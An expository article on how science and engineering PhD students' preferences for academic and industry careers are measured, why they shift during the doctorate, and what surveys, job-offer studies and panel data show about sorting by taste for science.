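# How PhD students' preferences for academic and industry careers form and change

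## What counts as a career preference and how it is measured

Most PhD students in science and engineering begin the degree wanting a faculty job like their supervisor's, and many stop wanting it before they finish. In a repeated survey of 854 students at US research universities, 80% found an academic career attractive early in the PhD, and nearly a third of those students no longer did three years later. In this line of research, an academic career means a university faculty post with an emphasis on research. Faculty posts that are mainly teaching count as a separate career, as does research in a company or a government laboratory.

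Researchers disagree about why PhD students lose interest in academic careers. Students may discover how few faculty posts there are, or they may find the job less appealing once they learn what it is like. Researchers disagree partly because "want", in ordinary speech, can mean several things that can change independently.

### Four answers from one student

Ines, an invented student, is in the fourth year of a chemistry PhD. She rates being a research professor as extremely attractive, five out of five. This is her stated preference, which is how attractive a person says a career is, ideally setting aside the chance of getting the job. She also thinks that perhaps one chemistry PhD in six will ever get such a post. This is a job expectation, a belief about how likely she or her peers are to get a given kind of job. She tells a friend that she will probably join a drug company. This is her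 career intention, which mixes her preference with her expectation. She then accepts the first firm offer she receives, from a government laboratory near her partner's work.

So a researcher would classify Ines as an aspiring professor, a future industry chemist or a government scientist, depending on which of her answers they collected.

The difference between finding a career attractive and intending to pursue it matters most when circumstances change. Suppose universities freeze hiring in a student's fourth year. Her expectation of getting an academic job drops and her intention moves further towards industry, but she finds a professor's life as attractive as before. A researcher who tracked only intentions would wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in academia. If the PhD itself had put her off, her attractiveness rating would have dropped too.

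### The wording of the question

For *Science PhD Career Preferences* (2012), Sauermann and Roach surveyed 4,109 PhD students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics at 39 large US research universities in spring 2010. To separate preferences from job prospects, they began their question with "Putting job availability aside, how attractive do you personally find". Students then rated each career on a list from 1 (extremely unattractive) to 5 (extremely attractive). The list included faculty posts centred on teaching or on research, research jobs in government, established firms and startups, and any other career.

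The opening words mean that Ines should answer as if she could have the post if she wanted it. That part of the questionnaire also began with an instruction to think of employment after graduation and after any postdoc, a temporary research position that is very common in some fields before a permanent job. Without this instruction, a biologist about to start a postdoc might have answered with the next three years in mind instead of her later career.

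Students rated each career separately and could give several the same top rating, so the share who "want" academia depends on how the analyst counts. In the life sciences, 34% of students called a faculty research career extremely attractive, while 53% rated no other career higher. *Junior S&E's and Academic Research Careers* (Sauermann, 2013) presents preliminary results from a 2013 follow-up that asked students to name the one career they most preferred, "assuming you had the choice". Among life scientists, 30% picked faculty research and another 23% picked faculty teaching. The follow-up took place three years after the first survey, so the 30% is not strictly comparable with the 34% and 53%, but any of the three could be reported as the share of life scientists who want to be research professors.

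Students may not be able to put job availability aside when they state their preferences. Sauermann and Roach concede that some may have stopped "wanting" posts they had realised they could not get, which would make the survey understate the appeal of academia, though they think the effect is small. Conversely, students may overstate their interest in academic research because it is the respectable answer. The survey invitation promised confidentiality to reduce this, but nobody knows how large either bias is.

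Questions about job expectations differ from questions about preferences. In Sauermann's follow-up, postdocs estimated the percentage of PhDs in their field who hold a tenure-track post (one that can lead to a permanent professorship) five years after graduating. This estimate is a belief about the field, so a postdoc could answer 15% and still put their own chances above 50%.

Many well-known surveys ask about likelihood instead of attractiveness. *More than academia*, Fawcett's 2026 report for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, examined UK PhD students' responses to surveys by the journal *Nature*. In 2019, 67% rated a career in academic research as likely or very likely. In 2025, 46% put academia first when they ranked the sectors they would most like to work in. Fawcett rightly warns against comparing the two figures. In 2019, 64% also said they were likely or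 very likely to consider a career in industry research, so many students must have said yes to both. A ranking allows only one first place, so the figure for academia would have fallen even if no student had changed their mind.

The 2025 survey also shows how hard it is to sort people's reasons afterwards. Of the 108 students who had not ranked academia first, 62% ticked the discouraging funding climate as a reason, 49% low salaries, 48% poor work-life balance, and 48% competition or a lack of jobs. They could tick more than one reason, and only 24% ticked that they were not interested in an academic research career. Fawcett concludes that most of these students turned away because of difficulties within academia and not out of preference. That seems too strong, because low pay and poor work-life balance are features of the job, and a student who dislikes a job for its features has a preference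 against it. Only the answers about competition and scarce posts clearly concern students' expectations of getting a job, while the funding climate could affect both preferences and expectations. The sample is also small, at 201 students who chose to respond, and *Nature* did not record their fields.

### Taste for science, and pay

Two students can give a career the same rating for different reasons, because each career combines many features. Researchers therefore often ask about those features too, using the term "taste for science". In *A taste for science*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. They write that this taste includes a desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and an interest in basic research.

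Basic research aims at fundamental insights or theories, while applied research aims to solve a practical problem. Independence mostly means research freedom, the ability to choose one's own projects. Publishing and recognition go together because scientists gain standing largely by sharing results that other scientists can read and use. But a person can value some of these things without the others. For example, someone may want to choose their own projects and care very little who reads about them.

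A PhD student may not have all of these tastes. In Sauermann and Roach's 2010 survey, students in the life sciences and chemistry were more likely to call applied research "extremely interesting" than basic research. Basic research ranked first only among physics students.

The discussion paper *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance*, which studies PhD scientists working in industry, defines taste for science as being motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contribution to society. Unlike Roach and Sauermann's definition, this one includes social contribution and leaves out publishing and peer recognition. A chemist who wants to work on cheap water filters and has no interest in publishing would score high on this definition and rather low on Roach and Sauermann's. In what follows, taste for science means the value a researcher places on basic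 research, independence, publishing and recognition by peers.

Surveys usually ask students to rate pay, like other features of an ideal job, from "not at all important" to "extremely important". These ratings don't require students to choose between features, so a student can call both salary and research freedom extremely important without showing which she would give up. Economists prefer to look for a compensating differential, the pay a person gives up to have a job feature they value, or the extra pay they must receive to go without it. If the student would take $100,000 from a company that lets her publish over $115,000 from one that does not, and the jobs are otherwise alike, then publishing is worth at least $15,000 a year to her.

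### Three ways to detect a change

The easiest way to see whether preferences change during the PhD is a cross-sectional survey, which compares students at different stages at one moment. Sauermann and Roach compared students who had not yet passed their qualifying exams with students who were on the job market or would be within a year. In the life sciences, 39% of the early group and 33% of the late group found faculty research extremely attractive. The groups differed more in the share who found it unattractive or extremely unattractive, which was 11% in the early group and 21% in the late group in the life sciences, and 22% and 38% in chemistry.

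First-year and final-year students are different people, however, and may have differed from the day they enrolled, which researchers call a cohort effect. A student who entered during a hiring boom may have come for different reasons than one who entered in a slump. Intakes can change quickly. In US science, engineering and health fields, the number of new full-time doctoral students fell by 9.9% between 2024 and 2025, while total full-time doctoral enrolment barely changed, according to *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). If the smaller intake also wanted different things, that would affect any comparison of current first-year and final-year students. Dropouts cause a similar problem, because they are counted in the first-year group but never reach the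 final-year one.

Researchers can avoid cohort effects by asking late-stage students to recall how they felt at the start of the PhD, as Sauermann and Roach also did. In the life sciences, 18.3% of late-stage students recalled rating faculty research highest at the start but no longer did, while 8.7% had moved the other way, a net loss of 9.6 percentage points. The table shows the recall results alongside the comparison of groups, using the share of students who gave faculty research their highest rating, including ties.

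| Field | Early-stage students | Late-stage students | Gap between groups | Net change by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 57% | 50% | −7 points | −9.6 points |
| Chemistry | 45% | 32% | −13 points | −5 points |
| Physics | 60% | 53% | −7 points | −12.8 points |

Both methods show a decline in every field, but its size depends on the method. Chemistry has the largest drop by one method and the smallest by the other.

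One likely cause is that people tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were, partly because they like to appear consistent. Sauermann and Roach therefore regard the recall figures as conservative estimates of change. The wording of the questions also differed. Students rated how attractive each career was to them now, but how certain they had been in the past that they wanted to pursue it, which is much closer to an intention. This may explain why government research gained 10.9 points in the life sciences and 13 in chemistry by recall, yet the early and late groups did not differ significantly in how attractive they found it. Few people start a PhD certain that they will work for the government, though a fair number may already like the idea, so switching from certainty to attractiveness would produce a rise even if preferences had not changed. Sauermann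 and Roach suggest job security and access to funding as reasons for a real rise.

The remaining method is a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions at two or more times. Students don't have to recall their earlier preferences, and each student's answers can be compared over time. In Sauermann's preliminary results, the share of life scientists who rated faculty research extremely attractive fell 12 points, from 38% in 2010 to 26% in 2013. That is twice the six-point gap between the early and late groups in 2010, so comparing groups may well have understated the decline.

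Panels, however, lose respondents. About 53% of the students Sauermann and Roach contacted again in 2013 replied, and if those who had lost interest in academia were less willing to reply, the measured decline would be too small. Everyone in a panel also lives through the same years, so the effect of tighter research funding between 2010 and 2013 could be mistaken for an effect of doctoral training. Some of the measured change is noise, because a student undecided between "neither attractive nor unattractive" and "attractive" may answer differently in the second survey without any real change of mind. When most students start by rating academia favourably, more of these chance changes will be losses than gains. Finally, two surveys three years apart cannot show when in that interval a preference changed, so they cannot confirm or refute the observation in *Navigating the path to a biomedical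 science career* that preferences often shift in the third year.

### Where new PhDs go

The job a graduate actually takes is the easiest of the four things to count. NCSES runs a yearly census of new US research doctorates, and the latest results cover the academic year that ended in June 2024. According to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, about 70% of the science and engineering graduates who answered the question had a definite job or postdoc lined up. Of the 27,126 who were staying in the United States, 46% were going to a postdoc, 28% to industry and 17% to an academic job other than a postdoc, based on the counts in NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate*.

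In these figures, science and engineering includes psychology, health and the social sciences. In the biological sciences, 65% were going to a postdoc and 11% to another academic job. In engineering, 47% were going to industry, and in computer and information sciences, which includes computer science PhDs who work on AI, 49% were.

Excluding postdocs, 52% of the graduates went into industry and 30% into academia. In 2004, 47% had gone into academia, according to NCSES's *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. "Academia" here covers any job at a university, medical school or community college, so even the 30% overstates the share starting an academic career in the narrower sense. Counting tenured and tenure-track posts gives a better idea. In 2023, about 42,750 people less than ten years past a doctorate in science, engineering or health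 held such a post, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions*. They were about one in seven of the roughly 313,500 people employed in the United States within about the same time of their doctorate, a total from NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation*. Some of the others were still postdocs.

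Sauermann and Roach argue that such numbers reflect people's preferences only if they had a choice of jobs. Where faculty posts are scarce, some of the chemists in industry are there because no university hired them. Sauermann's follow-up allows a partial check by comparing the jobs people held in 2013 with how they had rated that kind of job in 2010. Among those working in established firms, 84% had found such a job attractive, but only 63% had given it their highest rating, so more than a third had preferred another kind of job. For those in university posts, the figures were 94% and 86%. The sample left out everyone still in a postdoc, so it does not represent all graduates.

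Where new PhDs go can also change faster than their preferences plausibly do. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of new PhDs with a definite job or postdoc fell in every science and engineering field, while postdocs' share of these commitments rose by 8 percentage points in the physical sciences and 7 in the biological sciences. Industry's share of non-postdoc jobs had been falling in every field since at least 2022. Physicists and chemists probably did not come to like postdocs that much more within a year, and a shortage of company jobs would produce the same figures even if preferences had not changed.

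## The view that students arrive with different tastes and sort themselves by sector

On one view, PhD students end up in different sectors mainly because they wanted different things from the start. Some enter the degree wanting to choose their own problems and win the respect of other scientists, while others care more about pay or about building something people will use. Universities give researchers a fairly free choice of projects and reward them for publishing. Companies pay more and want research that leads to a product. Students choose the sector that suits them, a process economists call sorting. In *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili (2018) summarise earlier research as saying that scientists with a stronger taste for science tend to join academia, while those who care more about applied research and money go to industry.

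The sorting view requires that tastes settle before the PhD or early in it, and that they differ enough between people to decide which sector each person enters. The tastes need not be innate. Sorting would explain why universities can fill research posts at salaries well below industry's, and why many chemists in industry never wanted to be professors. It is also consistent with the fall in academia's appeal during the PhD. A student may care about the same things in her fourth year as in her first, and still rate a professor's job lower because she now knows how much of it is spent on grant applications, or because companies have started paying more.

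In a 2010 survey of about 400 science and engineering students, Roach and Sauermann tested which traits predicted a preference for research in industry over research in academia. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in "downstream" work, which is closer to a finished product. The finding about resources doesn't quite fit the view that industry attracts people who care less about research, because a student may want a company's instruments in order to do better research.

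### Two students and two jobs

Suppose two students, Mara and Jonas, can each choose between a job with research freedom that pays $150,000 a year and an otherwise identical job without it that pays $200,000. Mara would give up at most $30,000 a year for research freedom, and Jonas would give up as much as $70,000. Because the job with freedom pays $50,000 less, Jonas takes it and Mara takes the other one.

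Now suppose companies bid up salaries, as they have for AI researchers, and the job without freedom pays $250,000.

| Student | Yearly value of research freedom | What the $150,000 job is worth to them | Choice when the other job pays $200,000 | Choice when the other job pays $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | $30,000 | $180,000 | Job without freedom | Job without freedom |
| Jonas | $70,000 | $220,000 | Job with freedom | Job without freedom |

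Jonas switches because the pay gap, now $100,000, exceeds the $70,000 he would give up for freedom. He values freedom as much as before, but someone who knew only where the two of them worked might conclude that he had lost his taste for research.

Asking Jonas how attractive he finds each job would not necessarily prevent this mistake. Students are usually told to ignore job availability when they answer, but not to ignore pay. Jonas could honestly lower his rating of the job with freedom, or raise his rating of the other one, just because the salaries had changed.

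The example also shows that a market price reveals little about any one person's preferences. When the gap is $50,000, an observer can infer only that Jonas values freedom at $50,000 or more and that Mara values it at $50,000 or less.

### Several offers to the same scientist

Economists cannot measure how much pay scientists give up for freedom by comparing salaries in freer and less free jobs, because the scientists in those jobs differ too. For example, a very able biologist could earn $110,000 at a secretive company or $100,000 at one that lets her publish, while a less able colleague could earn $80,000 at the first or $73,000 at the second. If the able biologist takes the publishing job and her colleague takes the secretive one, the publishing job appears to pay $20,000 more, even though either of them would earn less in it.

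Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, controlled for ability by comparing several job offers made to the same person. A biologist's ability is the same whichever company makes the offer, so it cannot explain why one offer is higher than another. An offer also commits the company to employ her at that salary, which makes it better evidence than a guess about what she might earn elsewhere.

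Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoc and looking for a long-term job. He recorded the salary in each offer, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects. He also combined the three measures of openness into a single index. For a given scientist, offers with more room for science came with lower salaries. This was still true when Stern excluded academic offers, so low university pay alone did not explain it. When he compared offers across scientists without accounting for who had received them, offers with more room for science came with higher salaries, as Williams notes in *Scientific workforce* (2015), lecture slides for an MIT course.

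A company might also allow publishing because contact with outside science makes its researchers more productive, and then share some of the extra profit with them. This would push pay up. In Stern's model, as Williams sets it out, the difference between an open company's offer and a closed company's offer to the same scientist is

ability × (s − t)

where *s* stands for the scientist's share of the extra profit from openness and *t* for the strength of her taste for science. Stern's negative result means that *t* is larger than *s*. It also means that, if openness does raise profits, the discount understates how much scientists value doing science, because the profit share has already cancelled part of it.

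Williams also mentions that some biologists may accept lower pay now as an investment, because publications build a reputation that can lead to a better-paid job later. These biologists might have no particular taste for science.

The sample was small, with only 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one. All were biologists who had chosen to do a postdoc after the PhD, so they may well have cared more about science than students who went straight into industry. Stern also had to assume that more open companies were not more attractive in ways he did not measure, such as having pleasant colleagues or secure jobs. He found that accepted and rejected offers looked comparable, which makes it less likely that some offers were not serious. Candidates with one offer also looked comparable to those with several, which makes it less likely that the 66 were unusual among job-seeking biologists.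 But we can learn little from these checks about PhD students in other fields.

### What publishing is worth to different students

Stern's method gives an average across the people in his sample. To find out how much individuals differ, Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. An extended abstract of an earlier version, *The Price of Silence*, describes a survey of 1,400 life scientists. Each gave the lowest salary they would accept for an industry research job at companies that differed only in how much publishing they allowed.

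The median student in the larger survey wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). But 24% of the students put no value on publishing, while Sauermann and Roach found others who would refuse to give it up at virtually any price. Some of the life scientists in the earlier version seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

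Over a third of the students most likely to look for research jobs in industry would have given up publishing without asking for anything in return. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) had already reported that, among life scientists, those seeking industry careers cared particularly little about publishing. We would expect this pattern if students sort themselves by sector, since those heading for companies mind secrecy less even before they take jobs there.

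So a secretive company may not have to pay extra, even though the median student would demand it. If it needs only a few researchers, it can hire students who don't care about publishing. But it may get weaker scientists, because students who believed they were very able, and students at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay where publishing was allowed, so allowing it would not make them cheap to hire. This is compatible with Stern's result, since a strong scientist may accept less from an open company than from a secretive one and still cost more than a weaker colleague at either.

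The price students put on giving up publishing was also higher among those who cared about peer recognition or contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. However, the questions were hypothetical, so students lost nothing by naming a high price. The figures also cover only publishing. A student might happily give that up and still want a lot of money before letting a manager choose her projects.

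### A model of who goes where

Stern, like Sauermann and Roach, put a price on one feature of a job. *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?* (Agarwal and Ohyama, 2012) models how a whole population of scientists would divide between academia and industry, and between basic and applied research within each.

1. Scientists differ in ability and in whether they have a taste for the non-monetary rewards of academic research. In the model a person either has this taste or doesn't, and ability has no bearing on which.
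2. Employers differ in the equipment and other physical capital they provide. Universities give more of it to basic researchers, and companies give more to applied researchers. Agarwal and Ohyama base this on US research spending in 2003, when universities spent about $140,000 per basic scientist and $60,000 per applied scientist, while companies spent about $60,000 and $100,000.
3. Each scientist splits their time between learning, which raises later pay, and producing results, which earns money now. They choose the split that gives the highest lifetime earnings. Learning pays off most for able people with good equipment.
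4. Ability and equipment make each other more productive, so the ablest scientists and the best-equipped employers choose each other. In companies that employ both basic and applied scientists, the two kinds also make each other more productive. Strong ones therefore pair up, which raises the pay of both.
5. Each scientist then compares sectors. Those without the taste take whichever offers more lifetime pay. Those with it add the value of academia's non-monetary rewards to the academic side.

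If *G* is the extra lifetime pay in industry and *x* is the value of academia's other rewards, a scientist with the taste chooses academia when *x* is larger than *G*. This is the rule Jonas followed, applied to a whole career. *G* grows with equipment and colleagues' ability, so even scientists with the taste may choose industry if companies are well enough equipped. Agarwal and Ohyama therefore predict sorting by taste only where the non-monetary rewards are large and physical capital is fairly modest.

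They tested the model on 1995–2006 data from a US government survey of people with doctorates. The results for ability were as they expected. Among academics, those who had received a grant during the PhD were 13 percentage points more likely to do basic rather than applied research, while in industry a grant made no clear difference.

In the 2001 and 2003 surveys, 7,466 scientists rated how important nine job features were to them on a four-point scale. Scientists who rated salary one point higher were 12 percentage points less likely to work in academia. Those who rated independence one point higher were 10 points more likely to work there, and those who rated contribution to society one point higher were 11 points more likely. Intellectual challenge had no clear association with sector in this comparison, probably because nearly everyone rated it very important.

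These effects are sizeable, but people in the two sectors have similar tastes on average. Basic researchers in academia rated the importance of independence at 3.76 out of 4, and applied researchers in industry rated it at 3.60. For salary, the academic average was 3.39 and the industry average 3.45. The nine ratings together predicted people's sector rather poorly, with a pseudo R-squared (a measure of fit on which 1 would be perfect) of 0.06. Many people with a strong taste for science evidently work in companies. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* reports that they produce more novel and influential patents than their colleagues.

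In 1995 dollars, basic researchers in academia earned about $55,000 a year on average, and applied researchers in industry about $79,000. But academic basic researchers started with the lowest pay and then had the steepest rises, and they nearly caught up with industry towards the end of their careers. Agarwal and Ohyama conclude that part of the early gap is an investment in skills that pays off later. Counting all of a young professor's lost salary as the price of research freedom would therefore overstate that price.

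The survey cannot show that tastes came before jobs. The scientists rated the importance of independence when they were already working in academia or industry, so the same pattern would appear if professors had come to value independence after years of having it. The sample also counted postdocs as academics, including any who would soon leave for a company. Agarwal and Ohyama took actual pay into account, in case high earners simply rate salary as more important, and the results changed little. This check addresses only one of the ways a job might shape a person's answers.

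Agarwal and Ohyama assume in their model that tastes are fixed, and that scientists know their future earnings and never change careers. They defend the last assumption by noting that 97% of scientists in the survey did not switch between academia and industry. But scientists whose tastes have changed may stay because moving is difficult. Agarwal and Ohyama also acknowledge that scientific training shapes people's tastes, and that the work people do may too.

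### Whether preferences and intentions predict jobs

If students sort themselves by taste, their early preferences should predict where they later work. Sauermann's 2013 follow-up gives some support, since most graduates in established firms and in university posts had found their kind of job attractive three years earlier. This is weaker evidence if most students found both kinds of job attractive, because most graduates in either sector would then have liked it even without sorting.

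Roach and Sauermann also followed PhD graduates into their first jobs to see why some of the ablest joined startups. The trade magazine Lab Manager reports that high-ability graduates in startups earned roughly 20% less than their peers in established firms. Those who joined startups placed a high value on autonomy and on working with cutting-edge technology, and Sauermann thinks the non-financial benefits outweighed the lower pay for them. Unlike Stern's discount, the 20% gap compares different people, so it does not directly measure how much pay any of them gave up. Roach and Sauermann also looked at applications and offers, which helps to separate graduates who wanted to join a startup from those who could get no other job. The study also suggests that dividing careers into academia and industry is too coarse, since a student who wants autonomy may find enough of it in a small company.

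Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) tested intentions directly in *Matching or Clashing*. Around the start of 2020, they asked scientists in the German state of Thuringia how firmly they intended to take a job in a private company, how likely they thought they were to do so, and how often they looked at vacancies. They also asked whether a company or recruiter had offered them a job since 2015. In June 2023, they looked up where 469 of these scientists were working and found that 54 had moved to the private sector.

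The table divides the 469 people by whether they had received an offer and whether their intention to leave was above or below average. The numbers who moved are estimates based on the group sizes and correlations that Dreier and colleagues report.

| Intention to leave | Industry offer before the survey | Scientists | Moved to industry by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 72 | about 18 (25%) |
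| High | No | 132 | about 27 (20%) |
| Low | Yes | 83 | about 5 (6%) |
| Low | No | 182 | about 4 (2%) |

Within three and a half years, about 22% of the scientists with high intentions of leaving had left, compared with 3% of the others. Intentions therefore helped predict who would leave, although most scientists with high intentions stayed. Having had an offer made much less difference.

Dreier and colleagues go further and argue that scientists with an offer and no wish to leave were the least likely of all to go. They reach this result after adjusting for unobserved traits that might affect both which group a scientist was in and whether they left. In the raw numbers, these scientists left slightly more often than those with neither an offer nor an intention to leave, and only about nine people across the two groups left, so the claim depends heavily on the adjustment. Anyone who had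 accepted an industry offer between 2015 and the survey would also normally have left academia already and so been excluded from the sample. The scientists with an old offer and no wish to leave were therefore largely people who had already turned industry down, so it's not surprising that they stayed.

The study is weaker evidence about early tastes than about intentions. The sample ranged from doctoral researchers to professors, and about half had permanent posts. Scientists who were less satisfied with their current job were more likely to intend to leave, so some of these intentions probably came from bad experiences at work rather than from preferences they had as students.

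### Tastes measured only once

The main objection to the sorting view is that most of its evidence comes from asking people about their tastes only once. Roach and Sauermann's 2010 students had already begun their PhDs, the candidates who put a price on being able to publish in 2014 were close to finishing, and Agarwal and Ohyama's scientists already had jobs. A link between taste and sector at any of these points could mean that taste led to the choice of sector, but it could equally mean that a discouraging PhD both weakened a student's interest in basic research and made companies look better. Or a student who had already chosen a company, perhaps because her partner lived nearby, may have persuaded herself that she never cared much about publishing.

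Stern's comparison of job offers avoids the problem of differing ability, but it doesn't show whether biologists already had a taste for science when they started their PhDs. It shows that they would give up pay for science at the end of a first postdoc, after years in laboratories that rewarded publishing, and those years may have shaped their preference.

Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports on 854 students who answered the same questions twice, many of whom had lost interest in academia by the second survey. Their tastes may not have changed, since a student can rate a job differently while still wanting the same things from work. Researchers can check this by asking the same students, early and late in the PhD, how much they care about research freedom and basic research. If those answers hold steady while academia's appeal falls, students have probably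 learned something about the job or seen the pay change. If students also come to care less about research freedom and basic research, tastes formed before the PhD cannot be the whole explanation.

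## The view that the PhD changes what students want

A student can lose interest in becoming a professor for reasons that have little to do with her chances of getting the post. She may come to want different things from her work, or she may want the same things but conclude, after watching her supervisor for a few years, that a professor's job doesn't provide them. Roach and Sauermann list several features of the job that a newcomer could easily miss. Professors spend a lot of time winning grants and managing the money, and "doing research" often means running a laboratory where other people do the experiments. Because professors are free to choose their projects, they also have the burden of deciding which to start and when to give up on a failing one. Many applicants think little about careers before they enrol, so they learn most of this during the PhD.

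In both cases the PhD changes the student's stated preference. Roach and Sauermann's panel survey of 854 students helps distinguish them, because students rated both what they wanted from work and how attractive they found academia. Those who lost interest in academia also came to care much less about basic research and research freedom.

### The same students three years apart

In February 2010 Roach and Sauermann invited nearly 30,000 PhD students and postdocs at 39 large US research universities to take a survey, and 30% replied. The pair wrote to them again three years later. The panel consists of the 854 people who were in the first or second year of a PhD in 2010 and in the fourth or fifth year in 2013. By then, 85% expected to graduate that year or the next. Life scientists made up 37% of the panel and engineers 23%, and the rest were in physics, chemistry and computer science.

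In both 2010 and 2013, students rated a faculty research career from 1 to 5, putting job availability aside. Roach and Sauermann counted anyone who gave it a 4 or a 5 as interested. The share interested fell from 80% in 2010 to 60% in 2013. Across the whole panel, 25% lost interest and 5% gained it, while 55% were interested both times and 15% neither time.

Among the students who lost interest in an academic career, the average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.2, and two-thirds now called such a career unattractive or extremely unattractive. Meanwhile, 43% of the panel gave academia exactly the same rating both times. So a large minority turned against academia while most of the others stayed keen, rather than the typical student losing a little interest.

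Nearly 40% of students who at the start had called an academic career "attractive" (4) lost interest, against 22% of those who had called it "extremely attractive" (5). Part of this gap comes from the way loss of interest is measured, since a student who starts at 4 has to drop only one step to count, while one who starts at 5 has to drop at least two. The 22% is therefore more striking, because a passing bad mood could easily turn a 4 into a 3 but is less likely to turn a 5 into a 3 or lower.

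The table gives the results for the four largest fields. Computer scientists, whom the bottom row includes, lost interest less often.

| Field | Interested in 2010 | Stayed interested | Lost interest | Gained interest | Interested neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 83% | 59% | 25% | 4% | 12% |
| Chemistry | 60% | 30% | 30% | 8% | 32% |
| Physics | 92% | 66% | 26% | 4% | 5% |
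| Engineering | 76% | 52% | 24% | 6% | 18% |
| All fields | 80% | 55% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

Half of the chemists who started out interested lost interest, compared with 28% of the physicists, though the chemists' figure is rough because only about 64 of them were interested in 2010. The percentages who lost interest look similar across these fields because they are shares of all students, and far fewer chemists were interested to begin with.

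Men were more likely than women to start with an interest in academia (83% against 75%), and the gap was about the same size three years later. Almost the same share of men (24%) and women (25%) lost interest, so most of the difference between men and women in this panel already existed early in the PhD. The gap did shift somewhat by marital status. Early on, unmarried men rated academia higher than unmarried women did. By 2013 that gap had gone, and married women rated academia lower than married men did.

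Citizenship made more difference. US citizens and foreign students began with similar levels of interest (79% and 84%), but 27% of the citizens lost interest, compared with 16% of the foreign students. Roach and Sauermann do not explain this gap, which may not be unique to the United States. In *Mobility and career plans of international doctoral students in Germany*, Schiffer-Fiedler and Muschik report that 63% of international doctoral students there intend to stay in academia, compared with 25% of German students, and that differences in subject do not explain this. Their figures cover intentions at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether German students lose interest faster or start with less.

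### What else changed

In both years, Roach and Sauermann also asked students how interesting they would find different kinds of work and how important different features of an ideal job were to them. The percentages below are the shares of students who chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale. Students also rated their research ability relative to their peers from 0 to 10, where 5 was average.

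| | Stayed interested, 2010 | Stayed interested, 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 | Lost interest, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in basic research | 92% | 92% | 87% | 53% |
| Interested in applied research | 93% | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Interested in commercialising research | 42% | 38% | 44% | 55% |
| Consider research freedom important | 92% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
| Consider pay important | 79% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
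| Average self-rated ability | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Average number of publications | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In 2010 the two groups looked much alike. The students who would later lose interest were slightly less drawn to basic research and freedom, which slightly supports the view that students sort themselves by existing tastes. By 2013 the gap in basic research had grown from 5 points to 39, and the gap in freedom from 6 points to 27. Students' tastes in the first two years of the PhD could not have predicted most of that growth.

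The share of students who considered pay important rose by the same tiny amount among those who lost interest in an academic career and those who didn't. It should have risen more among those who lost interest if companies had drawn them away by making them care more about money. Students' estimates of the chance of getting a faculty post fell, but by similar amounts in both groups.

Interest in applied research fell by 10 points. If these students had simply come to prefer practical problems to theoretical ones, it would have risen or stayed the same, so some of them were probably tired of research in general.

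Many students also lost interest in academia without losing their taste for science. In 2013, 53% of those who had lost interest were still strongly drawn to basic research, and 61% still considered freedom important. At least one in seven must have given both answers. Their tastes may have weakened slightly, from "extremely interesting" to "interesting", which these percentages would not show. But for many students, the likelier explanation is that they still wanted to do science and no longer thought a professor's job was a good way to do it. Roach and Sauermann did not ask what students thought a professor's working week was like, so they could not test this directly.

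### Reading the regression

Changes in taste could be correlated with losing interest in academia because of a third factor. For example, US citizens might be more likely to lose interest in both academia and basic research. Roach and Sauermann therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each change is related to losing interest in academia while holding the others constant. They also held constant students' field, university, race, sex and citizenship, and changes in marital status and children.

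The model compares students who lost interest with those who stayed interested, and its results are relative risk ratios. In the whole panel, about 45 students lost interest for every 100 who stayed interested. The ratio for basic research is 0.47, so if a student's interest in basic research rises by one point on the five-point scale, the 45 is multiplied by 0.47 and becomes 21. If her interest in basic research falls by one point, the 45 is divided by 0.47 and becomes 96, roughly double. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so the true number after a one-point fall could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 122.

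The other ratios work in the same way:

- For research freedom the ratio is 0.67. A one-point fall in how much a student values it raises the 45 to about 67.
- For self-rated ability it is 0.83. A one-point fall raises the 45 to about 54, but this is one point on a scale from 0 to 10 and so a smaller step.
- For commercialising research it is 1.19. Here a one-point rise takes the 45 to about 54, though chance could more easily have produced this result.
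- For pay it is 1.03, which is close to no relationship at all.

Students who had begun to think more about their careers were also more likely to lose interest in academia, with a ratio of 1.26. This fits the idea that students learn what the job involves, although losing interest in academia also gives students more reason to think about other careers.

The same factors partly explain who gained interest. The value these students placed on freedom and their ratings of their own ability had risen relative to those of students who stayed interested, but their interest in basic research had not. With only about 40 of these students in the panel, the result for basic research is weak evidence either way.

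Roach and Sauermann found that the link between students' tastes and their ratings of academia was almost the same in 2010 and 2013. In both years, being one point more interested in basic research multiplied the odds of giving academia a higher rating by about 2.5. This suggests that academia lost appeal because fewer students liked basic research, rather than because students stopped counting it in academia's favour.

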